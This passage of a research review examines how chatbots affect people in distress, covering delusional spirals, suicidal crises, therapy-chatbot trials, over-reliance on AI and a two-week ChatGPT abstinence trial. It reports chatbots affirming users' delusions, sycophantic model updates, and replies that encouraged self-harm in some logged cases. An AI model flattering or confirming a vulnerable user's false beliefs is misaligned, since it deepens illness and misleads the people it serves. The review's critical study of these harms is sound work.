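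Buck and Maheux's survey suggests that people at risk bring such suspicions to chatbots, and chatbots confirm them fairly often. In a study described by The Washington Times (2026), psychiatrists gave ChatGPT 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make and 79 ordinary ones. Every version they tested had a high rate of inappropriate replies to the psychotic statements.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) provides experimental evidence that confirmation makes people more confident. Participants tried to discover a hidden rule while interacting with an AI agent. In a task of this kind, the rule might be "any increasing numbers" while a participant suspects "even numbers." If the AI offers only examples like 4, 6, 8, the participant will become surer without getting any closer to the answer. A popular chatbot's default behaviour had much the same effect as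 confirming evidence, making participants more confident but no more accurate. However, these were ordinary people with harmless beliefs, and a wrong guess about a rule is very different from a delusion.

Even a careful thinker can go wrong in this way. Suppose someone gives a suspicion a 1% chance of being true and assumes a chatbot agrees with true suspicions twice as often as with false ones. On that assumption, she should double her odds each time it agrees. If the chatbot actually agrees with everything, its agreement isn't evidence, but five agreements will still take her from 1% to 24%. A person who starts at 10% and reasons the same way from the same replies will reach 78%, and so will end up thinking the suspicion is probably true.

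Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a perfectly rational user and found that a sycophantic chatbot could make that user certain of something false. This could happen even when the chatbot never made false claims, and even when the user knew it might be sycophantic. A simulation can show that this is possible, but not how often it happens to real people.

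### Testing the loop in real conversations

The most direct evidence comes from Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*. They obtained 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had become delusional while using chatbots. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers then tried to predict the labels from earlier messages. For users, the equation was roughly:

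log-odds of a delusional message = h + p(earlier delusional chatbot messages) + q(earlier delusional user messages)

Here h is the user's baseline, and older messages count for less. A similar equation predicts the chatbot's messages. If users influenced chatbots but not the reverse, p would be zero. Removing p made the predictions much worse (the test statistic was 2,988, and about 8 would have been statistically significant).

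The fitted equations describe four kinds of influence:

| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until it halves | Average over the conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect faded almost immediately. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. On average, the chatbot's later messages were influenced most by its own earlier ones, with an increase of 1.09 in log-odds, which roughly triples the odds. Once a chatbot had joined in a delusion, it tended to continue, which kept the delusion in the conversation even after the user was contributing less to it.

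Mehta and colleagues consider this the first quantitative evidence for the loop. But earlier messages can predict later ones without causing them. If a person's mania intensifies over an evening, both sides of the conversation may become more delusional even if the chatbot's messages don't affect the mania. The labelling could also have exaggerated the link, because the language model labelled each message after reading the three before it. It may have labelled a vague reply such as "yes, exactly" delusional only because of what the chatbot had just written.

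The labels are also rather uncertain. When the language model flagged a user's message, the typical judgment of three human raters agreed with it about two thirds of the time. By Mehta and colleagues' definition, 22% of all messages endorsed a delusion. Using a broader set of labels on nearly the same logs, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found signs of delusion in more than 45% of messages (*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*).

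The last step of the loop, in which the user returns with a larger suspicion, has the least support. A yes-or-no label shows that a delusion is present, but not that it has grown or that the person believes it more firmly. Case reports do describe growing delusions, and *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. But without a comparison to similar people who did not use a chatbot, it is hard to know how much of that growth would have happened anyway.

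### Suicidal crises

There is even less evidence on suicidal crises. The potentially harmful cases in the Danish records included six patients with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Eleven of the 185 reports to the Human Line Project mentioned suicidal thoughts, and four relatives or friends reported a death by suicide. None of these figures shows whether a chatbot made a crisis more likely.

Reverse causation is especially plausible here, because people in despair often look for someone to tell, and a chatbot is available at any hour. A conversation about suicide might help if it leads the person to seek support. The effect depends a good deal on how the chatbot replies. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, 69 messages expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm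 in about 10%.

Researchers have not established which users are most at risk of a crisis that a chatbot makes worse. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* identifies several possible warning signs of a marked deterioration, including compulsive use, disrupted sleep, withdrawal from other people and a growing preoccupation with the chatbot. Some of these are also common symptoms of depression.

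### Coincidence, reverse causation and media coverage

Sceptics can explain many individual cases as coincidence. Suppose that 25 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year. At that rate, around 225,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users would have a first episode each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Many would talk to it about their delusions, and some of their families would blame it.

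A collection of cases therefore cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis, but chatbots could still be harmful. If they raised the rate of new cases by 5%, about 11,000 more people would become ill each year, but a single hospital would struggle to notice the difference.

Reverse causation is just as hard to exclude. People who are becoming psychotic may withdraw from others and sleep less, which leaves more time for a chatbot. But a person who turns to a chatbot because she is ill may still be harmed by it, if its agreement makes her more convinced of her delusions. Ms. A's logs are consistent both with illness increasing her chatbot use and with the chatbot strengthening her delusions.

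A further objection is that the alternative to a sycophantic chatbot might not be much better. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work. To measure how much harm a chatbot does by agreeing, researchers would have to compare its replies with those the person would otherwise have received.

Media coverage also affects which cases come to light. The Human Line Project began collecting reports in August 2025, after months of news stories about AI and psychosis. Most of the cases with a known start date began between April and September of that year. Morrin and colleagues point out that OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. The clustering might reflect that update, growing use of AI, or people recognizing their own experience in the news.

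The Danish records are less open to this objection because clinicians wrote the notes as part of ordinary care, and the search ended in June 2025, soon after the wave of press coverage began. But clinicians are also more likely to notice problems they have learned to look for.

*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. I agree that this is unproven, but I still give considerable weight to Sarma's second possibility, that chatbots worsen illness in predisposed people, because chatbots often agree with delusional statements and agreement makes even healthy people more confident. I would be surprised if people who were losing touch with reality were immune to this.

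Sarma and his colleagues plan to gather better evidence by working with Stanford researchers to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. This could show whether intense use begins before or after symptoms worsen. Researchers could also randomly assign consenting users at elevated risk to either their usual assistant or a version that agrees less readily, then track their symptoms and sleep for several months. This would avoid giving people a chatbot designed to make them delusional, which would be unethical.

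## When do people in distress benefit?

Far more people turn to AI with ordinary depression, anxiety or stress than with delusions or suicidal crises, and some of them get better. In several randomized trials, using a chatbot built for treatment for a few weeks reduced depression symptoms by a small to moderate amount. In a trial with 977 students, lonely students benefited most. There is much less evidence about people with severe mental illness, whom researchers often exclude, or about general-purpose assistants, which people use without a clinician monitoring them.

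### Who asks AI for help

*AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* is a survey of 584 adults in Israel who use generative AI. Of these, 29.3% had used it for emotional support or advice on coping, as had 47.0% of those in severe distress. The figures apply only to people who already use AI, and they include anyone who had turned to it for support even once, according to Blizovsky (2026) on the Israeli science news site Hayadan.

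Distress was the main predictor of seeking support from AI. People who worry about being abandoned sought it more often, mostly because they were more distressed. People who are uncomfortable with closeness sought it less often than others who were equally distressed, so they may be as reluctant to confide in a chatbot as in a person.

Other surveys also link distress to using AI for mental health support. Neuroscience News' *Young People Turn to AI for Mental Health Support* reports that American college students with severe depression, severe anxiety or suicidal thoughts were about twice as likely as others to use AI for support. A survey of 1,500 young adults, published in *JAMA Network Open*, found that those who had recently used AI for their mental health had more symptoms of depression and anxiety. They also talked more with friends and family but did not get more professional help.

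Futurism's *AI Distress* describes a survey of 5,663 adults in six European countries. In all six, users of "chatbot friends" had poorer mental wellbeing. Savolainen, one of the researchers, suggests that people may start using these products because they are already struggling, which could explain the results.

### What Replika's student users reported

In an early and often-quoted study, *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Most were lonely, and 30 of the students (3%) said Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide.

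Those 30 reports deserve to be taken seriously, but they can't show how many lives Replika saved, or whether it saved any. People are not good at judging what they would have done without something. The survey also had no comparison group, and it covered people who were still using Replika, so it would have missed any student who felt worse after talking to it and deleted the app.

Later research has not settled the question. Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial studied social health, not suicidal thoughts. In their review of human-like chatbots, Li and colleagues judge the evidence for short-term symptom relief to be strongest for chatbots built for treatment. They describe the evidence that companion chatbots reduce loneliness over the long term as still emerging.

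### Trials of chatbots built for treatment

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested Therabot. A team at Dartmouth College developed it and trained it on dialogues that experts wrote to resemble cognitive behavioral therapy, in which people learn to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested Kai, which combines exercises similar to those in this therapy with open conversation. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary ChatGPT with ChatMind, a chatbot that steers people towards small practical steps.

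All three trials measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The table shows how much further scores fell with the chatbot than without treatment.

| | Therabot | Kai | ChatMind and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 210 American adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating | 977 distressed students in Israel | 147 adults, none in psychiatric treatment |
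| Comparison | Waiting list | Waiting list, or group therapy | No treatment |
| Extra fall in depression | 3.5 points after 4 weeks | 1.9 points after 12 weeks | 0.47 standard deviations (ChatMind) and 0.44 (ChatGPT) after 3 weeks |
| Use | 95% used it at least once | 61% still active in week 12 | 39% (ChatMind) and 62% (ChatGPT) completed all sessions |
| Supervision | Staff checked conversations and stepped in | Clinicians reviewed signs of acute distress that software had flagged | Automatic safeguards only |

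Kai's 1.9 points are about 0.37 standard deviations, so its effect is similar in size to those of ChatMind and ChatGPT.

Therabot's result is the most impressive, though less so than the headlines suggest. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depressed users' symptoms fell by 51% from their own level eight weeks earlier. But according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), depression scores had fallen after four weeks by 6.13 points among Therabot users and by 2.63 points, or 43% as much, among people on its waiting list.

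A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat. In MindSite News' *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, the chair of a psychotherapy advocacy group objects that the control group did nothing and that Therabot's developer ran the trial. Heinz and colleagues themselves call for a trial against an active alternative.

ChatMind and ChatGPT did not differ significantly on any measure, so some of the benefit may come from talking about one's problems three times a week, or from expecting this to help. But with 44 people in one group and 60 in the other, the margin of error is about 0.39 standard deviations, and the study could have missed a useful difference between the chatbots. The benefit itself is also uncertain, because neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety, wellbeing or scores on a second depression questionnaire.

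In the Kai trial, some students attended weekly group therapy in person. Kai did better than group therapy on anxiety, wellbeing and life satisfaction, but the anxiety scores (from 0 to 21) contain a surprise:

| | Before | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 |

More than half of Kai's advantage comes from the other students getting more anxious. Perhaps the twelve weeks were stressful for everyone and Kai, which was available at any hour, helped students cope. That would be a benefit, but it is different from curing an anxiety disorder. The group therapy was also easy to outperform, since it did no better than a waiting list. Kai's advantage was still there three months later among the 629 students who answered the final questionnaires.

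Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, find modest benefits that vary a lot. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 14 trials of generative chatbots and found an average benefit of 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.59). It estimates that the effect in a new setting could be anywhere from −0.85, a serious harm, to 1.67, a very large benefit. The range may be this wide partly because the trials have little in common. One took place in an English course and another among patients considering knee surgery, so the average is weak evidence about people in distress.

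The pooled results for anxiety are worse than Kai's. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a benefit of 0.40 standard deviations for depression and almost none for anxiety (0.03). *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* found a similar benefit for depression (0.43) among adolescents and young adults, but the estimate for generative chatbots alone was too imprecise to be statistically significant. Chatbots that choose from prepared answers had the most reliable effect.

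### Why the worst-off often improve most

People who begin a trial with severe symptoms often improve more than others. This can happen for three reasons, only one of which is that the treatment works better for severely distressed people.

Suppose some people usually score 15 on the PHQ-9 but score 18 when they join a trial, partly because they sign up in a bad week. Others, who usually score 5, join in a good week and score 4.

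| | Severe symptoms | Mild symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| On joining | 18 | 4 |
| Eight weeks later, without a chatbot | 15 | 5 |
| With a chatbot that removes a fifth of anyone's symptoms | 12 | 4 |
| With a chatbot that does so only for people with severe symptoms | 12 | 5 |

Without a chatbot, the severely depressed group improves by 3 points and the other group gets slightly worse. This is regression to the mean, and a researcher with no control group could easily mistake the improvement for a benefit of using the chatbot.

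In the third row, the chatbot reduces everyone's symptoms by a fifth. This takes 3 points off the higher score but only 1 off the lower, because people with severe symptoms have more room to improve. A regression on point scores will show moderation here, which is right in a practical sense, since severely depressed people do improve more. But any treatment with the same proportional effect would produce this pattern, so it gives no reason to prefer a chatbot. The chatbot itself works differently for the two groups only in the last row. The two kinds of chatbot differ by just one point among people with mild symptoms, so a trial would need to be very large to tell them apart.

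Two trials show how much can change without treatment. Among students who began the Kai trial above the cutoff for post-traumatic stress, 58.3% of Kai's users had dropped below it after 12 weeks, but so had 54.3% of those on the waiting list. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial in which patients waiting for therapy from Britain's National Health Service could use a chatbot called Wysa. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. Only 76 patients took part and 30 were lost to follow-up, so the trial can't rule out a benefit. But someone who compared only Wysa users' scores before and after would have credited Wysa with the whole change.

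### Did loneliness, support or severity change the benefit?

Shoshani and colleagues had enough students to test whether Kai's effect varied with students' characteristics. The table shows how many more points anxiety fell with Kai than on the waiting list, for students who scored low or high on each characteristic.

| Characteristic | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1.14 | 2.92 |
| Perceived social support | 2.65 | 2.11 |
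| Anxiety about abandonment | 1.55 | 2.60 |
| Discomfort with closeness | 1.99 | 2.41 |

Loneliness made the largest difference. Lonely students also improved more on depression (2.11 points versus 1.23) and wellbeing (9.42 versus 4.88, on a scale where the average student began at about 53). The other three characteristics changed only the effect on anxiety, and only slightly. The researchers tested four characteristics against five outcomes. Of these 20 tests, only those for loneliness with anxiety and with depression would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple testing.

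Regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation, because lonely students on the waiting list should also have drifted back towards their usual scores. It is harder to dismiss the explanation that lonely students had more room to improve, which they probably did, since lonely people tend to be more anxious. In group therapy, too, anxiety fell more among lonely students, as we would expect if they gain more from any help.

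Wellbeing followed a different pattern. Lonely students gained more wellbeing than others from Kai but less than others from group therapy. Room to improve can't explain this difference, since they had the same room in both. Perhaps lonely people find it easier to write to a chatbot than to open up to a group of strangers. The group-therapy analysis was exploratory, but it is the best sign so far that a chatbot may suit lonely people in particular.

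Lonely students also wrote about twice as much to Kai, some 2,490 words a week compared with 1,217 among the least lonely. Students who sent more messages improved more, and in an exploratory analysis the number of messages accounted for the whole link between relationship difficulties and lower anxiety. But students chose how much to write, and people tend to keep using something that is helping them.

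The trial provides less evidence about severity. Among Kai's users, anxiety at the start was the strongest predictor of anxiety at the end. After adjustment for loneliness, support, attachment and use, students who began one point higher finished about 0.55 points higher, so they improved by about 0.45 points more. Regression to the mean would produce such a figure even if Kai did nothing. To learn whether severity changed the benefit, researchers would have to compare it with the same figure for students on the waiting list.

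The other trials were too small to show whether severity affects how much people benefit. If researchers split Therabot's 210 participants into a more severe and a less severe half, the margin of error on the difference in benefit between the halves would be about 0.54 standard deviations. Within one of the three diagnoses, with about 70 people each, it would be over 0.9. For ChatMind it would be over 0.8. None of these trials would reliably detect a chatbot helping severely depressed people half a standard deviation more or less than others. Pooling trials has not solved the problem either, because Zhang and colleagues had only enough trials to test three moderators, and chose human assistance, the type of control group, and whether the chatbot was mainly social or mainly for tasks.

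### Would an ordinary assistant help as much?

It is encouraging that ChatGPT did about as well as ChatMind, even though it then ran on GPT-4o, a model several generations behind today's. But the researchers told participants to talk to it as if it were a therapy chatbot, three times a week for at least ten minutes, and to stop after three weeks, which is not how people ordinarily use it. Ben, who goes over his breakup with an assistant every night, has no such schedule and no end date. Kai and ChatMind both guide people through exercises or towards a next step, but Ben's assistant has no plan for moving him from the breakup to something he could do about it.

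The people in the trials also differ from many who turn to AI in distress. Shoshani and colleagues excluded students with severe psychiatric disorders, and Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* notes that participants in the Therabot trial's eating-disorder group were at high risk but did not have an established disorder. Most of the psychiatric patients whose delusions chatbots seem to have reinforced would not have qualified for trials like these.

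Supervision may matter most. In the Therabot trial, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected the chatbot 13 times for inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. That is a lot for 106 users, even if some needed help more than once, and for a chatbot whose developers had spent years preparing it for this work. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, said that no generative AI was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health.

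Kuta and colleagues had no staff monitoring their 104 chatbot users and report no safety incidents among them. With so few people, the true rate of serious incidents over three weeks could still be as high as 3%. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 incidents for every million people in distress who used an assistant in the same way.

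## Does state matter in work, study and everyday tasks?

Most people use assistants for ordinary tasks such as writing, finding information and fixing code, where the main danger is over-reliance. People who trust AI a lot or don't enjoy hard thinking are more likely to accept its mistakes. Researchers know much less about the effects of temporary states. They have studied time pressure to some extent but seem to have hardly tested stress, fatigue, mood or anxiety.

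Practical use can also affect people's social lives. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the people who became slightly less lonely when they gave up AI had mostly used it to get things done.

### Appropriate reliance and over-reliance

Suh and colleagues describe appropriate reliance as accepting correct recommendations while recognizing when the system is wrong. Appropriate reliance differs from trust, which is an attitude, and from problematic use, which depends on whether people can control their use. Someone who uses an assistant for five minutes a week can still over-rely on it by believing everything it says.

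Suppose Ben answers 100 yes-or-no questions at work with an assistant that gets 80 of them right. The table uses a four-way breakdown that *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) describes in slightly different terms.

| | AI is right (80 answers) | AI is wrong (20 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Ben accepts | 76: appropriate reliance | 16: over-reliance |
| Ben rejects | 4: under-reliance | 4: appropriate rejection |

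Ben gets 76 + 4 = 80 answers correct. Ana, who is more sceptical, accepts 68 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones, so she also gets 68 + 12 = 80. Compared with Ben, she loses eight correct answers by being cautious but avoids eight mistakes.

Ben's habit did no visible harm while the assistant was usually right. But suppose the questions get harder and the assistant is right only half the time. If both accept the same shares of right and wrong answers as before, Ben's accuracy falls to 57.5% and Ana's to 72.5%.

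People can accept an AI's advice more often without using it better. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that assessed both photographs and technical specifications. When people could see that the two assessments agreed, they accepted the AI's advice more often. But the researchers had set the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more.

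### Confidence in oneself and in the AI

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically during 59% of them, for example by checking a fact or revising a prompt. For each task, they also rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in the AI's ability to do it, their own ability to do it without AI, and their ability to evaluate the result.

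| Difference | Change in the odds of critical thinking |
|---|---|
| One point more confidence in the AI | −50% |
| One point more confidence in one's own ability | +30% |
| One point more confidence in evaluating the AI's output | +36% |
| One standard deviation more inclined to reflect on one's work | +68% |

If someone has a 60% chance of thinking critically about a task, one more point of confidence in the AI lowers that chance to about 43%. General trust in AI made no difference once the statistical model included confidence in the AI for the particular task. The same person might check a legal letter carefully but accept a meeting summary without checking it, so in this respect confidence in AI is more like a state than a trait.

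The survey can't show how much of this was over-reliance, because Lee and colleagues didn't know which AI outputs were wrong. Someone who skips checking a simple grammar correction may be relying on AI appropriately. People also reported their own critical thinking, and those confident in their abilities may just be more inclined to say they think critically.

Self-confidence may also be a proxy for skill. Fifty-eight participants described difficulty checking the AI's answers, often because they didn't know enough about the subject. Others doubted their ability to do a task, such as writing a legal letter, and accepted the AI's version by default. If they were bad at the task, relying on the AI may have been the right decision, although they would also have had trouble noticing an error.

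The timing of confidence measurements matters. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, participants who were more confident while using AI relied on it more, while those who were more confident without AI relied on it slightly less, a result of borderline statistical significance. Confidence during AI use may come partly from the AI, so it is a poor sign of independent judgment.

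### Need for cognition

Psychologists call the enjoyment of effortful thinking "need for cognition." Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured it in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered reasoning questions for which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Some could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

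People with access to the chatbot consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Shaw and Nave call adopting AI answers with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender." It was more common among people with higher trust in AI, lower need for cognition and lower fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems).

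Need for cognition also mattered in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants discussed five difficult questions with an AI that argued for an answer. The researchers measured how often the AI persuaded people after it had been consistently right or consistently wrong in earlier conversations. People with a high need for cognition resisted persuasion best, but that isn't quite the same as judging well, since someone who rejects all advice also resists persuasion.

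Feedback made a large difference. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not:

| | Persuaded by an AI that had been right | Persuaded by an AI that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people did not learn to distrust an AI that kept misleading them. The questions were unusually hard. When Jones and colleagues tested them on students, the average score was 47%, slightly worse than guessing between the two options. But people often ask assistants about things they don't know, and outside an experiment they may never find out whether the answer was right.

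People who enjoy reasoning are often better at it, so some of their apparent protection against over-reliance may come from being able to spot the mistake. The participants were also not randomly assigned different levels of need for cognition (how much someone enjoys thinking), so I would not conclude that people can avoid over-reliance by enjoying thinking more.

Caring more about the answer doesn't reliably protect people either. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, rewards for correct answers, together with feedback, did not eliminate the harm from a faulty chatbot. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that access to AI advice reduced accuracy by about 18 percentage points when nothing was at stake and 16 points when something was. People with AI advice were also more confident and less willing to admit they didn't know. In *Raising the Stakes*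 (2025), higher stakes tended to make people defer more to incorrect AI, although the evidence was weak.

### Time pressure, stress and fatigue

In the pathology experiment, 28 participants used AI both with and without time pressure. Their reliance, measured by how far they moved from their own judgment towards the AI's, averaged 0.54 under time pressure and 0.48 without it. Forty-four of Lee and colleagues' participants also mentioned lack of time as a reason for not thinking critically at work. One was a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job.

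It can be sensible to rely more on AI when short of time. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, correct chatbot answers made up for some of the accuracy that people lost under time pressure. Incorrect answers reduced accuracy whether or not people were rushed.

*Offloading Score* (2026) uses the link between time pressure and reliance, which it treats as established, to validate a new measure of reliance. Researchers gave programmers either one hour or four for a task, assuming that a good measure would show more reliance in the one-hour group.

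But more time doesn't always mean less reliance. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a study in which people were more likely to abandon their first decision for the AI's recommendation when they had longer to decide. Perhaps the extra time let them see that the recommendation was better than their first guess. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of emergency medical services, cites evidence that people rely on AI more when they have little time to observe before interacting with it, and are less likely to follow its advice blindly when they have enough time to consider it afterwards.

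The effect of stress is harder to predict. According to the same study's review of earlier research, stress can lead people to reject correct solutions, delay decisions or depend too much on mental shortcuts, so it could cause either under-reliance or over-reliance. Anxiety might also cause either, by making some people check everything twice and others too unsure of themselves to overrule the assistant.

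Fatigue presents a similar problem. Al-Refai and colleagues cite research in which tired radiologists searched images less systematically. AI could be especially useful to them because it might point out something they missed, but they might also be less likely to notice its errors.

None of the experiments described here made people stressed, tired, sad or anxious and then tested whether they accepted more wrong answers. Ben's poor sleep might explain some of his 16 mistakes, but there is little evidence for this. A hospital could test the effect of tiredness by giving the same staff similar cases, some with incorrect AI advice, at the start and end of their night shifts.

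### Learning with AI

AI can help students complete an exercise but reduce what they learn from it. Al-Refai and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which students solved more mathematics problems with GPT-4 but later did worse on their own than students who had not used it. In another study, people who wrote essays with AI had more trouble recalling what they had just written.

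However, AI can improve learning when it gives students more to do. Al-Refai and colleagues also cite two studies of AI-generated practice questions. In one, students who used them did better in their final exam. In the other, retention was 89% among students exposed to such practice and 73% among those who were not. Practice questions make students retrieve what they know, a step they can skip when AI gives them a finished solution.

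*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses a similar distinction to explain why students who used generative AI spent less time on mathematics problems and retained less. A student who uses a calculator still has to decide how to solve the problem, but she can leave that reasoning to generative AI as well. The loss varied with students' age and with supervision, so access to AI doesn't inevitably cause it.

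These studies suggest that whether people gain or lose from using AI depends on how they engage with it. But the comparison is weak evidence because the studies covered different subjects, tools and students. Students who choose to do extra practice may also be more diligent. A better study would give everyone the same assistant, randomly assign some to ask for explanations and others to ask for answers, and then test them without AI a few weeks later.

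People's goals at work probably matter too. One of Lee and colleagues' participants asked ChatGPT to fix code, then made sure he understood the solution well enough to fix the problem himself next time. Only 13 of the 319 participants mentioned developing their skills as a reason to think critically. Someone with a deadline in an hour may also want to learn but not have time.

AI use can harm skilled people too. Al-Refai and colleagues cite a study in which good readers understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original, perhaps because the summary left out important details. Suh and colleagues mention a year-long study of cancer specialists in which immediate performance gains could hide a gradual decline in expertise and independent judgment.

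### Following personal advice

People also follow AI's advice about their own lives. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to AI for 20 minutes about topics such as health, careers or relationships, and later reported following its advice. But they may not follow it blindly. In a separate experiment, people seldom adopted moral advice that the AI justified badly.

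People can follow advice without benefiting from it. To find out whether the advice helped, researchers would have to compare the wellbeing of people who received it with that of similar people who did not.

### Two weeks without an assistant

The trial by Zhao and colleagues is the best test so far of how practical AI use affects people's social lives. All 625 participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84.4% used it most often for productivity. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

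In an experiment described in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. The one-day break was partly meant to make it harder for participants to guess the study's aim. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

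The table shows how much more each outcome changed in the two-week group than in the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent socializing | +0.13 | No |
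| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | Yes |

The difference in time spent socializing was not significant on average, but it grew over the two weeks. The effect of 0.10 on loneliness is small and would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate.

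Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants replace small exchanges with other people. In 7.7% of the two-week group's written answers, people described turning to others for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or discussing ideas with colleagues. Other participants mentioned having more free time or being more present in conversations, so the replaced exchanges may not be the whole explanation.

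In an exploratory mediation analysis, time spent socializing and satisfaction with social interactions a week into the break statistically explained part of the fall in loneliness, which fits this account. As in the Replika trial, though, the researchers did not randomize the proposed mediators.

### Dropout, compliance and the change of analysis

Of the 625 participants, 500 completed the survey at the end of the two weeks. Dropout was about 14% in the two-week group and 26% in the one-day group. Payment probably contributed to this difference, since people could earn an $80 bonus for two weeks without AI but only $5.71 for one day.

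Unequal dropout could have made the benefit of giving up AI look larger or smaller than it was, depending on who left. Zhao and colleagues used a statistical method that allows for missing answers, but it assumes the data they had account for who left.

Among those who finished, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully. The extension could detect messages to ChatGPT from a phone but not messages to other assistants, so some violations may have gone unnoticed. If people in the two-week group secretly used AI, the trial probably understates the effect of giving it up completely.

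The researchers also departed from their preregistered analysis. They had planned to compare final scores after adjusting for initial ones, but their main analysis used every survey wave and adjusted for demographic characteristics. This was a reasonable way to use more of the data, and a version closer to the original plan gave estimates similar in size and direction. Still, the p-value for loneliness was 0.028, close enough to the usual threshold of 0.05 that another reasonable analysis might not have been significant. The researchers had planned the sample to detect an effect of 0.30, three times what they found.

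Participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, so their expectations could also have affected their answers. OpenAI funded participants' payments through a research grant but had no role in the design or analysis.

### Who benefited most from the break?

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the effect depended on how people had used ChatGPT before the trial. Daily time spent using AI made no difference. People who had held an account for longer had a greater reduction in loneliness, and the effect was about 0.11 larger for each standard deviation of account age. The researchers suggest this may be because assistants become more embedded in people's routines over the years. But people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways, such as their jobs or how comfortable they are with technology.

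Neither measure is a psychological state, and the main results do not include a test of whether initial loneliness or mood changed the effect. Lonely people might benefit most because they need the extra contact more, or least because they have fewer people to turn to. These possibilities would have been hard to distinguish in this trial. If researchers split the sample into a lonelier and a less lonely half, the margin of error on the difference in effect between the halves would be about 0.18 standard deviations, nearly twice the average effect.

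The sample probably also left out some of the people for whom state matters most. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone who depends on an assistant to get through the day might well have refused.

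## Do models behave differently with vulnerable users?

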